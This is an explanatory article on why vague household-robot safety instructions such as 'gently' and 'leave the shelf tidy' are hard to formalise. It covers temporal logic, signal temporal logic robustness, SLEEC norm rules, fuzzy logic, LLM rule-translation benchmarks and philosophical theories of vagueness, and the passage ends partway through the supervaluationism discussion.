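# Gentle force and tidy placement: robot safety principles that are hard to specify formally

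## Safety rules about how well a robot does something

Most robot safety rules concern things that must or must not happen. For example, an industrial arm must stop when somebody opens the gate, and a delivery robot must keep off the road. People also give robots rules about manner and degree. A carer wants a robot to use appropriate force, and a householder wants it to handle the crockery gently and put things down neatly. A safety rule that describes degree or manner without stating a threshold is a *soft safety principle*. Engineers find such principles hard to write in a form that a program can check, and many now use a learned score or an AI model to decide instead.

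Suppose a home robot has just emptied the dishwasher, and its owner tells it to put the wine glasses back gently and leave the shelf tidy. The owner has also given it two standing rules: never enter the corner with the baby's play mat, and turn the stove off after use.

Robots of roughly this kind are already at work in San Francisco, where some residents can hire a humanoid from Tau Robotics for $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 households, CBS News reported in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Remote technicians in VR goggles supervise the robots and step in when one gets stuck. In the same report, Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that humanoids are heavy, can hit people while getting up from a fall, and can pinch with their grippers. For now, a technician can decide that a movement looks too rough. Tau expects to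 phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, and something else will then have to make that decision.

### What a program needs in order to check a rule

A *formal specification* is a rule written in a language with exact semantics, so that a program can decide whether a behaviour satisfies it. To write "turn the stove off after use" this way, an engineer starts from *atomic propositions*, basic statements that are true or false of a single state of the world, such as "the stove is on". The engineer also needs a *labelling function*, which takes a state and returns the atomic propositions that hold in it. This function may look up a variable in a simulator or, on a real robot, read the position of a knob from a camera image.

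The checker then goes through the recorded states in order. For each state labelled "stove on", it searches for a later state labelled "stove off". If there is none, the robot broke the rule. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The rule "never enter this zone" is even simpler because it needs only one proposition, that some part of the robot is inside the boundary, and that proposition must be false in every state.

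Even precise rules leave some choices to make. If a rule says only that the stove must eventually be turned off, a robot that leaves it burning all afternoon has not yet broken the rule. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, therefore attaches a five-second timeout to every "eventually". *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing the safety of household agents, sketches an oven rule with a ten-minute limit. Someone had to choose both limits, but they only add a deadline to a condition that is already clear, such as whether the oven is on.

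The difficulty with "gently" comes earlier, in the labelling function, which determines whether a proposition is true in a given state. Zhan and colleagues take this function as given and use only propositions that current household simulators can supply, such as whether an oven is on, whether a paper towel lies near it, or whether a sharp object is on a seat. An engineer could add a proposition named "glass set down gently" in a few seconds, but would still lack a procedure that takes a state (or a second's worth of contact forces) and returns true or false.

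### Checked and judged properties

A *checked property* is one that a program decides by evaluating an explicit formula or limit. A *judged property* is one that a person, a learned score or a model decides without an explicit definition. The owner's four instructions fall on either side:

| Instruction | The question to decide | What settles it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter this zone | Is any part of the robot inside the boundary? | Coordinates | Checked |
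| Turn the stove off after use | Did the stove go off before the deadline? | The stove's state and a clock | Checked |
| Put the glasses back gently | Was the handling gentle enough for these glasses? | An observer's opinion, or a model's | Judged |
| Leave the shelf tidy | Does this arrangement count as tidy in this house? | An observer's opinion, or a model's | Judged |

A checker can give the wrong answer to a well-defined question, for example when a camera misreads the stove knob. With a judged property, two people can disagree even when both can see everything relevant.

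By choosing a numerical limit, an engineer can turn a property that people have to judge into one that a program can check. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, did this for a robot that helps people get dressed. They took 146 safety requirements in ordinary English and rewrote them with FRET, a NASA tool that generates temporal logic from structured sentences. "Timely" became five time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. These values came from an expert's experience of running dressing experiments in the laboratory, and the team spent about ten hours with that expert clarifying requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues write that FRET exposed the ambiguity but could not determine the right bound. A program can now check whether the robot meets the 30-second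 limit, but people still have to judge whether 30 seconds is timely for the person being dressed.

An engineer can do the same for the wine glasses by choosing a *proxy measure*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the vague property, and setting a limit on it. For gentleness, the proxy could be peak grip force. The program then checks whether the robot stays within the limit, but a person still has to judge whether doing so counts as handling the glasses "gently".

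There is good evidence for using a formal definition where one exists. Zhan and colleagues let an AI agent revise its plans after feedback from either their formal checker or a language model acting as judge. The checker's feedback improved the agent's safety score by 10.8%, and the judge's feedback improved it by 5.2%. The judge labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, including runs where it flagged the wrong hazard. This is a strong argument against asking a language model whether the stove is off when a program can check. It is weaker evidence about the wine glasses, because the hazards in the test, such as metal in a running microwave, had already been defined, and no comparable answer key exists for "gently".

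### Rules in English

This difficulty is an old one. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the ASIMOV benchmark of robot safety questions, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall roboticists saying in 2009 that they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into robots because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" But in the original article, *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, Singer (2009) attributes the line about English to one roboticist, Daniel Wilson. Rodney Brooks of the company iRobot said only that he could not build the laws into his machines.

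Language models reopened the question because they accept a rule in ordinary English as input, so no one has to translate it into propositions first. A developer can now write a list of behaviour rules in ordinary language, called a robot constitution, and put it in the prompt of the model that assesses or chooses the robot's actions.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so it can be given a photograph of the shelf and asked "is this tidy?" A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers make a VLA by taking a VLM that has learned from web images and text and training it further to output actions, as Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. A VLA usually produces a short run of future movements, which the robot carries out before querying the model again. Robots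 running some proprietary VLAs can clean homes that were not in the training data. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from autumn 2026, instead control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code.

Control code can include a force limit for "gently", which an engineer can read. A VLA receives the word as part of its instruction and outputs movements without a stated force threshold.

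*Tabero* (2026), however, describes a VLA with added touch sensing whose grip force changes with the adverb in the instruction. Its average grip force was 32.4 newtons for "firmly" or "tightly" and 3.7 newtons for "gently" or "softly". Adverbs missing from the training data produced forces in between, with "lightly" at 14.5 newtons and "forcefully" at 18.1. So "lightly" produced about four times the force of its near-synonym "gently", and nearly as much as its opposite, "forcefully". The robot also completed fewer tasks under the gentle adverbs (52%) than under the firm ones (86%). The model has clearly learned some link between adverbs and force, but the link looks loose for adverbs it wasn't trained on. The experiment also doesn't show whether 3.7 newtons is gentle for a thin-stemmed glass.

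### Two meanings of "soft"

Researchers in robot planning use "soft" in a different sense. For them, a *soft constraint* is a precisely stated rule that a planner may break but is penalized for breaking.

In *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, Rahmani and O'Kane (2020) give a planner a mission it must accomplish and a list of *n* soft constraints, ranked from most to least important, all written in temporal logic. Breaking constraint number *i* adds *n*<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> to a plan's total penalty, and the planner searches for the plan with the lowest total that still accomplishes the mission. In their hospital example, a robot must keep delivering first aid items to two departments and medicine to the pharmacy, and must visit maintenance regularly. The four soft constraints have penalties of 64, 16, 4 and 1. Each penalty is larger than the sum of all the lower ones, so the planner never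 breaks an important constraint to satisfy less important ones.

Constraints 3 and 4 conflict because constraint 3 forbids carrying first aid items and medicine at the same time, while constraint 4 requires the robot to carry both whenever it leaves the warehouse. The algorithm's plan satisfies constraints 1 and 3 and breaks 2 and 4, for a total penalty of 16 + 1 = 17. At every step the robot either is or is not carrying both kinds of item, so the program can determine exactly which rules the plan breaks.

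Whether a rule is vague is separate from whether a planner may break it. If the owner let the robot cross the play corner when the only other route was blocked, "never enter this zone" would become a soft constraint, but the zone's boundary would be just as precise. "Never grip a person's arm roughly" can be absolute even if "roughly" is undefined. The rule list in *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robots controlled by AI planners, vaguely calls for handling fragile objects "with appropriate orientation and placement". Close by, it states that no user approval can override a hard safety constraint.

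PDDL3, the planning language in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), can express preferences, which a planner satisfies where possible, as well as constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy. Even a preference for gentle movement requires the planner to recognize when a plan breaks it. One constraint in *SafeGen-LLM* prohibits placing any block on top of a fragile block, and a planner can apply it because somebody has already marked which blocks are fragile. Nobody has marked which movements are gentle, so a planner cannot tell which plans to penalize.

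### Injury, breakage and taste

Only some instructions about how a robot should do a task concern safety, and one way to identify them is to ask what happens if the robot gets them wrong. If the robot closes its gripper on the owner's arm as they reach for a glass, it bruises them. If it puts a glass down too hard, the glass breaks and leaves splinters on the shelf. If it clears the table but leaves a knife at the edge, the knife could hurt a small child. But if it leaves the glasses in a crooked row or mixes the red-wine glasses with the white, the owner may be annoyed and nobody is hurt.

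The word "tidy" covers both safety and neatness. A glass that sticks out over the edge of a shelf is untidy and dangerous, while a crooked row is only untidy. The *LEASH* rules require a stable and clear support area before the robot lets go of an object, but they don't require rows to be straight.

Sermanet and colleagues use the term *semantic safety* for common-sense safety constraints that are too many to list, such as carrying a wine glass upright and not pointing a knife at anyone. However, they mainly measure "desirability", which they chose because it is broader and more continuous than a yes-or-no question about injury. They acknowledge that it includes preferences and varies with the context and the person. People voted on part of the data to settle the labels. Voting is a sensible way to label properties that depend on judgment, but a single desirability score does not separate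 hazards from preferences, so agreement about crooked rows could in principle offset disagreement about knives. How much this matters depends on the mix of questions, and many of the published examples are plain hazards, such as leaving the kitchen with the stove on.

Whether a rule concerns safety or taste also depends on the scene. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas notes that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto a hand is not. His co-author Alexander Robey adds that robots used to get by with shutting down at predefined limits, because their designers could anticipate most of the risks. Risks in a home are harder to predict. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) supplies part of the missing context by turning general safety principles into rules for the objects present, before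 considering the user's instruction. This can determine which objects a rule covers, but not how much force is too much for them. Putting a steel pan down hard makes a noise, while the same force would break a wine glass. Clutter on a shelf is likewise a matter of taste unless the shelf hangs over a cot, where a falling object could hurt a child.

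## What happens when "gently" and "neatly" are translated into logic

Suppose an engineer tries to write all four of the owner's instructions as formulas. The usual starting point is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which makes statements about a single sequence of states, such as a recording of everything the robot did between opening the dishwasher and closing the cupboard. A formula combines atomic propositions, here *p* and *q*, with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and with four temporal operators:

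| Formula | Read as | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| X *p* | next *p* | *p* holds at the following step |
| F *p* | eventually *p* | *p* holds now or at some later step |
| G *p* | always *p* | *p* holds now and at every later step |
| *p* U *q* | *p* until *q* | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step before then |

Only "next" and "until" are basic. "Eventually *p*" is short for "true until *p*", and "always *p*" is short for "not eventually not *p*".

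The two standing rules are easy to write. "Never enter the play corner" becomes G ¬InPlayCorner, and "turn the stove off after use" becomes G(StoveOn → F StoveOff). Without the outer G, the stove formula would apply only to the first state of the recording, when the stove is probably off anyway.

Even a crisp rule takes some care to translate. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) turned an instruction not to pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge into a formula of the form ¬Held(pie) U InFridge(fish). Standard "until" (U) requires its second condition to come true at some point, so a robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone breaks the formula, although most people would say it had followed the instruction. Logic also has a weaker "until" without this requirement, so the mistake is easy to fix once somebody notices it.

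### A correct formula for "tidy"

"Leave the shelf tidy" also has an obvious translation:

G(done → Tidy(shelf))

Here "done" becomes true when the robot reports that it has finished. The formula is well formed and captures the structure of the instruction, which allows the shelf to be in any state while the robot is working but requires it to be tidy at the end. A program can parse the formula, combine it with the stove rule and check the two for contradictions. These steps don't depend on what "Tidy" means, so they would work the same way if the engineer replaced "Tidy" with "Dusty" throughout.

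As with "gently", the difficulty with "neatly" is in the labelling function. One engineer's function might return true when the glasses stand in a straight row, and another's when the cupboard door closes. Because both engineers have written the same formula, no test of logical equivalence will detect this difference.

Having an expert review the formulas doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues had a language model translate household rules into LTL and a human expert check the results, because experts find it easier to verify a formula than to write one. Their system then tracked the truth of each proposition and blocked any action that would break a rule. An expert would be right to approve G(done → Tidy(shelf)), but Yang and colleagues say their system can detect every violation in advance only if it has "perfect truth value functions". In their simulated experiments, they read the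 truth values from the simulator, which wouldn't work for "tidy" because no simulator has a variable for it.

The engineer could define Tidy in terms of simpler propositions, such as that every glass is upright, no glass is within 3 cm of the edge, and no glass is more than 1 cm out of line. A program can check all of these. But a shelf with a dishcloth stuffed between the glasses would pass, and one with the glasses in two neat groups by size would fail. The engineer can add a condition for each such case, but most new conditions require someone to choose another number.

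This partial definition may still be useful because its first two conditions cover much of what makes an untidy shelf dangerous. Householders are most likely to disagree about the third.

"Gently" is also hard to translate because it describes a movement, while an atomic proposition describes a single state. A photograph of a glass on a shelf does not show whether the robot lowered it or dropped it the last centimetre. The engineer therefore needs a logic that works with measurements taken over time.

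### Signal temporal logic and its margins

The basic statements of *signal temporal logic* (STL) compare a measured quantity with a constant, as in "contact force is at most 5 newtons". Its temporal operators can include time windows, so F<sub>[0,10]</sub> means "at some point in the next ten seconds". For a given recording, STL also assigns each formula a number called its *robustness*, which is positive if the recording satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the number is the margin of satisfaction or violation.

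The robustness of "the signal is at least *c*" is the signal minus *c*, and the robustness of "the signal is at most *c*" is *c* minus the signal. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Take the rule "contact force is always at most 5 N", and suppose the robot's sensor reads 1, 3 and 4.2 N as it sets down a glass. The three margins are:

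- 5 − 1 = 4
- 5 − 3 = 2
- 5 − 4.2 = 0.8

"Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is 0.8 N. If the last reading had been 6.5 N, the robustness would have been −1.5 N.

STL can therefore express degree, which LTL cannot, but only relative to the 5 N limit that someone chose. If the limit were 4 N, the same motion and the same three readings would have a robustness of −0.2 N, meaning the robot broke the rule. If it were 10 N, the robustness would be 5.8 N.

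The margin depends only on the peak force, so it doesn't measure gentleness. A robot that never touches the glass gets the highest possible margin, 5 N. A robot that presses steadily at 4.2 N for a minute gets the same 0.8 N margin as one that reaches 4.2 N for an instant. The margin is also the same whether the force lands on the thick base of the glass or on the rim.

Combining several measurements also requires choosing how to scale them. Suppose the engineer adds a second limit, that the glass must touch the shelf at no more than 0.05 metres per second, and the robot manages 0.02. The speed margin is 0.03 and the force margin is 0.8, in different units. "And" returns the smaller number, 0.03, so speed seems closer to its limit. If the engineer divides each margin by its limit, speed has 60% to spare and force only 16%, so force is now closer. The scaling doesn't affect whether the robot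 passes, but it changes which part of the movement a planner will work on when it tries to increase the margin.

### Fragile objects in STeP

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot planner built around signal temporal logic (STL). A vision-language model receives an instruction and a picture of the scene, splits the task into steps, and picks constraints for each step from a fixed library of measurable predicates. An ordinary program with no AI model in it then compiles these choices into STL formulas.

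The system mostly uses model-predictive control to move the arm, which means it plans a short movement, carries out the first part and then plans again. The planner looks 1.6 seconds ahead and searches for movements with low cost and high robustness. A monitor tracks the robustness during execution and calls the VLM again when something goes wrong.

The exact minimum in "always" is awkward for planners that improve a movement by following gradients, so Torshizi and colleagues replace it with a smooth weighted average of the margins. Each margin *m* gets weight *e*<sup>−β*m*</sup>, so the worst moments count most, and β controls how closely the average follows the true minimum. For forces of 1, 3 and 5.2 N under the 5 N limit, the true robustness is −0.2. The smooth version also gives −0.20 with β = 5, but with β = 1 it gives about +0.07, so a small breach looks like a pass. An engineer who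 plans with the smooth version should still use the exact minimum to check whether the robot kept to the limit.

The system does well on precise instructions. On 49 simulated tasks with added constraints, it completed the task and met every constraint 80% of the time, compared with 14% for a small VLA called SmolVLA and 20% for a version of the same planner that used a plain cost function instead of STL. The constraints concerned space, logic and time, such as keep-out regions, the order of steps and deadlines. None of these categories covers the manner of a movement. In one of the team's example instructions, the user asks for an object to go 8 cm to the left of a pink mug within 5 to 8 seconds, but a user who says "gently" gives the system no numbers.

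The tests on a real robot arm covered handling fragile objects, avoiding regions, sorting objects and sharing a workspace. The STL version beat the cost-function version in all four categories, and by the most on fragile objects. Torshizi and colleagues do not name the predicate that represents "fragile" when discussing this result. The robot's log records joint positions, gripper positions and impedances (how stiffly the arm resists being pushed), so the predicate could plausibly be a limit on one of these, but this is a guess.

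STL treats every predicate as a signal minus a threshold, and both versions of the planner used the same predicates. The comparison is therefore good evidence that STL helps a robot respect a limit on fragile objects, but very little evidence about whether the limit suited them. Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed library keeps the system from generalizing to entirely new tasks, and suggest that a future version could propose its own predicates. Someone would then have to check whether a predicate a VLM invented for "fragile" corresponded to how fragile an object is.

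### Mistakes on rules that do have formulas

So far the engineer has written the formulas by hand. Developers would like language models to do it, and to plan accordingly. In the 2026 revision of their SENTINEL framework, Zhan and colleagues tested how well models manage this with household rules that do have exact formulas. They evaluated the models at three levels:

- **Semantic level.** The model receives a safety rule in English, together with the available objects and propositions, and writes an LTL formula. A program tests whether the formula is logically equivalent to a reference that experts prepared.
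- **Plan level.** The model writes a high-level plan for a household task, and a program checks the plan against the LTL rules before anything moves. The first two levels used 91 long tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome.
- **Trajectory level.** The agent carries out its actions in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more physical detail, in 211 scenes. The checker merges five runs of each task into a tree of possible futures. It then applies *computation tree logic*, which adds "on every path" and "on some path" to the temporal operators.

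The rules fall into two classes. State invariants forbid certain states, either always ("never put a sharp object on a seat") or under a condition ("when the stove is on, keep paper away from it"). Ordering constraints require one event to follow another.

Zhan and colleagues left out rules that simulators could not support. They write that current household simulators lack the finer physics needed for rules about deformation or heat exposure, and the accurate timing needed for rules with deadlines. They mention STL as a future extension that would cover speed and force limits. So even if the owner of the wine glasses settled on a limit of 5 N, this test could not include it.

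The table gives the results for agents that worked from text, in percent. The weakest models did not go on to the trajectory level.

| Model | Formulas equivalent to the reference | Plans with no violation | Trajectories with no violation | Trajectories both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 | 96.5 | 34.9 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1 | 91.2 | 26.9 | 11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 91.9 | 55.0 | 41.2 |
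| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 89.9 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 86.5 | 30.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 38.2 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 3.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | no usable output | 0.0 | – | – |

Even the best model got about one formula in six wrong when translating rules about ovens, liquids and sharp objects, although each rule had a correct formula and the model was given a list of the permitted propositions. Apart from the smallest, the models almost never made grammatical errors, so most of the wrong formulas were well formed but meant something else. In a more detailed breakdown, the older GPT-5 matched the reference on 99.3% of ordering constraints but only 36.7% of state invariants. Conditional prohibitions were the hardest to translate, because the model has to identify the condition and attach it to the right objects.

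Translating well and acting safely were rather different skills. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the most accurate formulas but produced safe trajectories only about a third of the time. GPT-5.5 wrote less accurate formulas but produced safe trajectories about twice as often. The drop from plans to trajectories is hard to interpret because the two levels used different simulators and tasks, but Zhan and colleagues traced many of the failures to the step from plan to movement. In one case, the plan to pick up a wine bottle and open an overhead cabinet looked safe, but the robot hit something when it opened the cabinet while holding the bottle. Swapping the two steps might not have helped, because the open cabinet could have blocked the way to the bottle.

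Agents that also received camera images were often safer but completed fewer tasks. Their safety rates were 67.8% for GPT-5, 56.9% for GLM-4.6V, 55.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 77.3% for Gemma-3-27B. Gemma had the highest rate, but it was both safe and successful in only 15.6% of runs, and an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to break a rule. All of these models now have stronger successors, which will probably make fewer of these mistakes. Better translation would still not settle what "tidy" means, because the reference formulas contain no such word.

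One vaguely worded rule in the study is that a lit candle must never be close to anything flammable. Zhan and colleagues defined "close" as within 0.5 metres. This seems reasonable, because everyone agrees that distance is what matters and an overcautious limit does little harm. But Zhan and colleagues point out that some tasks require a lit candle on a table with flammable things on it, to provide light. A simple override that blew out the candle whenever something flammable came near would defeat the purpose of those tasks. "Tidy" is harder to define than "close" because people don't agree on what to measure.

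In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and called specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. These scores are far below the better ones in the table, but the language and tasks were different. Dantas and colleagues also give most of their main findings the lowest certainty rating, because each rests on only one or two studies.

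Another benchmark, *SAFEMIND* (2025), defines three types of constraint, and each is either satisfied (1) or not (0):

- A factual constraint requires a condition to hold at every step.
- A causal constraint requires one action to come before another, such as releasing the pressure before opening a pressure cooker.
- A temporal constraint requires an action to fall within a time window, such as turning off the stove within two steps.

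None of the three definitions allows for "somewhat gentle" unless someone first picks a cut-off. The benchmark's developers also could not check compliance with these definitions by program, because the wording of instructions varied too much to translate reliably into logic. They instead described the expected behaviour in English and had a GPT-4 model judge whether each action sequence complied, so the verdict on each true-or-false constraint depends on how the model interprets the English.

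### Rules with exceptions

Another approach starts from the values behind a rule. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed a way to turn social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms into conditional rules for machines, known as *SLEEC rules* after the initials. The method is a natural candidate for formalizing "gently" because many soft safety principles come from such norms. A carer, for example, handles people gently partly out of respect for them.

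Townsend and colleagues use a robot that helps people get dressed as their example. People first list the principles that apply, such as privacy and autonomy. They look for concrete stand-ins for each principle, match these to things the robot can sense or do, and write simple rules. They then ask users, carers, lawyers and others what could go wrong with each rule, and add exceptions until nobody raises a new concern.

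Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a formal language for writing these rules. A rule has the form "when this event happens, then do that", often with a time limit, followed by any number of "unless" clauses. The conditions are Boolean expressions over *measures*, values the robot can read, such as whether the user is busy. In their example, a care robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call for four minutes. A separate rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

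Automated checking found two problems in these rules. If someone on the floor refuses help and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, one rule requires the robot to call for help and another forbids it. The rules also forbid calling for help when the person is unconscious and cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute and applying it only when the person is responsive, so the robot would need a new ability to detect responsiveness.

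A designer could easily miss these serious faults in a long list of rules. The checker can show that a four-minute ban conflicts with the smoke alarm rule and a one-minute ban does not, but it can't show whether one minute is a respectful time to wait after somebody has refused help.

The owner's instruction only partly fits this format. An engineer could write "when a glass is clean, then put it on the shelf, unless the shelf is full, in which case ask the owner". But "gently" has no obvious place in the rule, because the response in a SLEEC rule is an event and the rule controls when it happens. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise describes SLEEC rules as covering how a system responds to particular conditions, not its overall goals or behaviour. The engineer could define a separate action called PutDownGently, but that would leave "gently"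 undefined. Adding an exception for contact forces above 5 N would again require the engineer to choose a limit.

SLEEC rules leave much to people, as their developers acknowledge. Townsend and colleagues write that applying a principle "always involves judgement", and that a set of privacy rules need not capture everything respect for privacy involves. People choose the principles, the stand-ins and the exceptions. They may fail to agree, and Townsend and colleagues accept that some moral conflicts have no resolution. Calinescu and colleagues add that nobody has a clear test for when a set of rules is sufficient. They regard cancelling the robot as a good outcome if the people involved cannot agree on the requirements. An earlier paper, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), gave the rules a precise logical form so that standard reasoning programs could apply them,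 but still called an ethical review of the entire system essential.

Some SLEEC rules contain vague words. One requires a care robot to open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but to open them even then if the user is "highly distressed". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) handles these words with *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1.

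For "dressed", the user gives each kind of garment a score. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a nightgown 0.8 and socks 0.1. The robot adds up the scores and treats the user as dressed if the total reaches 0.8, a threshold the user also sets. A top with trousers passes at 0.9, and a top with socks fails at 0.5.

To decide whether a user is "highly distressed", the robot uses their age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. The program calculates how well these values fit various combinations of "low", "medium" and "high". Each combination has a distress level of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the program averages these levels, giving more weight to combinations that fit better. In the worked example, the result is 0.635, which is above the cut-off of 0.6 set by Assadi and Inverardi, so the robot opens the curtains.

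Fuzzy logic keeps the degrees for longer than LTL does, but the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed, so the calculation ends in a threshold. The 0.8 threshold is easier to justify than the 0.6. The user picks the 0.8, which seems right because the user's own privacy is at stake. The 0.6 depends on how the designers drew the boundaries between "medium" and "high" distress, and is questionable even on their own terms. If only those two levels contribute to the average, a score of 0.635 puts 55% of the weight on "medium". Their scale for a 40-year-old also counts any heart rate from 90 to 153 as medium, so somebody sobbing with a pulse of 110 would not register as high on that measure.

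## Why no threshold for "gentle" or "tidy" is the right one

Every attempt to translate the owner's instructions has ended with someone choosing a number, such as 5 N for the contact force or 1 cm for how far a glass may stand out of line. The right number is hard to find for at least six different reasons, and whether better sensors or a larger survey could reveal it depends on the reason.

### Six sources of difficulty

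Suppose the robot sets a glass down with a peak force of 6 N and a faint clink, and the owner can't say whether that was gentle. More information sometimes helps, as when the force reading shows that the clink came from another glass. But the owner may study the reading, watch the video in slow motion and still have no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry calls a borderline case "relative" if a better method of inquiry could settle it, and "absolute" if no method could.

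"Gentle" also depends on what the robot is handling. A grip of 30 N is gentle for a crate of bottles but could crack an egg. An engineer can deal with much of this by setting a separate limit for each comparison class, such as "gentle for an egg". But some grips are borderline gentle even for an egg, just as some people are borderline tall even for their own population, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives.

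It is also unclear what a threshold for "gentle" should measure. One robot might lower a glass with only 2 N of force but drag it 10 cm along the shelf, while another sets it straight down with 5 N. Force, speed, sliding and noise all seem relevant to which robot was gentler, but the meaning of "gentle" doesn't determine how to weigh a centimetre of sliding against a newton of force.

"Tidy" describes a whole shelf, not any single glass. If five glasses stand 10 cm apart and a sixth stands 14 cm from its neighbour, the robot could even out the row by moving the sixth glass or by spreading out the other five, so no particular glass is in the wrong place. The engineer therefore has to write conditions about relations between glasses, and twelve glasses form 66 pairs. This makes the formula longer but not necessarily vague, because a program can check a condition on the whole row, such as "all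 gaps are equal to within 1 cm".

People also want different things. The owner may want the glasses grouped by size, while the owner's partner may want the ones they use most at the front. Both rules could be perfectly clear. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recalls that umpires in baseball's two major leagues used to call strikes differently from the same written rulebook, yet no umpire was free to use the other league's criteria. A household can have a settled practice like this, and a robot could learn it, but that doesn't help a couple who disagree about how to arrange their shared kitchen.

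The last difficulty comes from cases nobody foresaw. Say the owner buys a rack that holds each glass in a spring clip, and a glass clicks into place only when the robot pushes with 15 N. Under a 5 N limit, the robot can never put the glasses away. When giving the instruction, the owner had no view about whether a slow, steady 15 N push is gentle.

### From 3 newtons to 300

Borderline cases cause more trouble than the clinking glass suggests, because they seem to allow an argument from a light touch to a crushing one:

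1. A force of 3 N on the glass is gentle.
2. If a force is gentle, then a force 0.01 N greater is also gentle.
3. Therefore, a force of 300 N is gentle.

The second premise looks hard to deny. A hundredth of a newton is about the weight of a paper clip, and nobody holding the glass would feel the difference. But applying the premise 29,700 times, starting from 3 N, leads to the conclusion that 300 N, roughly the weight of a 30 kg load, is gentle. If we start instead from the fact that 300 N is not gentle, the same steps in reverse lead to the conclusion that 3 N isn't either.

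This is a *sorites* argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. Historians usually credit the original, about grains of wheat, to Eubulides in the 4th century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry. The argument works for any word that applies at one end of a scale, doesn't apply at the other, and seems unaffected by any single small step in between.

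In classical logic, anyone who rejects the second premise must accept that some force is gentle while a force 0.01 N greater is not. A program with a 5 N limit has such a cutoff between 5.00 and 5.01 N. This avoids the paradox, but the engineer who wrote the program can't use the meaning of "gentle" to justify the cutoff.

Something similar can happen in engineering. Suppose the robot sometimes fails to seat a glass, so a developer raises the limit by 0.1 N in a software update, and no owner notices. After fifty such updates, the limit has doubled from 5 N to 10 N. To prevent this, someone has to refuse one of the increases, even though each is too small to be worth refusing on its own.

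### Three ways to block the argument

*Epistemicism* accepts the sharp line. In *Vagueness*, Williamson (1994) defends the view that one grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, although nobody can know which. For the wine glass, there would be a greatest force that still counts as gentle, perhaps 6.83 N, and the second premise would be false at that point.

*The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) holds that epistemicists must explain two things: why anyone should believe in these cut-offs, and why nobody can locate them. Williamson's answer to the first is that a word's boundary depends on how all its speakers are disposed to use it, in some way too complicated to work out. His answer to the second is that knowledge requires a *margin for error*. If the cut-off for "gentle" lay between 6.83 N and 6.84 N, somebody who called 6.83 N gentle would be right, but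 only by luck, because they would probably have said the same of 6.84 N and been wrong. They therefore wouldn't know that 6.83 N was gentle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the link between use and boundary must itself be unknowable, since nobody could recognize the correct link without already knowing the boundary.

A designer who accepts epistemicism should stop looking for the boundary and set the limit well inside the range of clearly gentle forces. Engineers likewise leave a safety margin below a material's breaking strength, although they can measure that strength by breaking a few samples.

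*Supervaluationism* instead treats the meaning of "gentle" as incomplete. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, illustrates this with an invented meaning for "nice". A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and the definition leaves the numbers from 13 to 15 undecided. A *precisification* completes a word's meaning without changing the clear cases. On Fine's account, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

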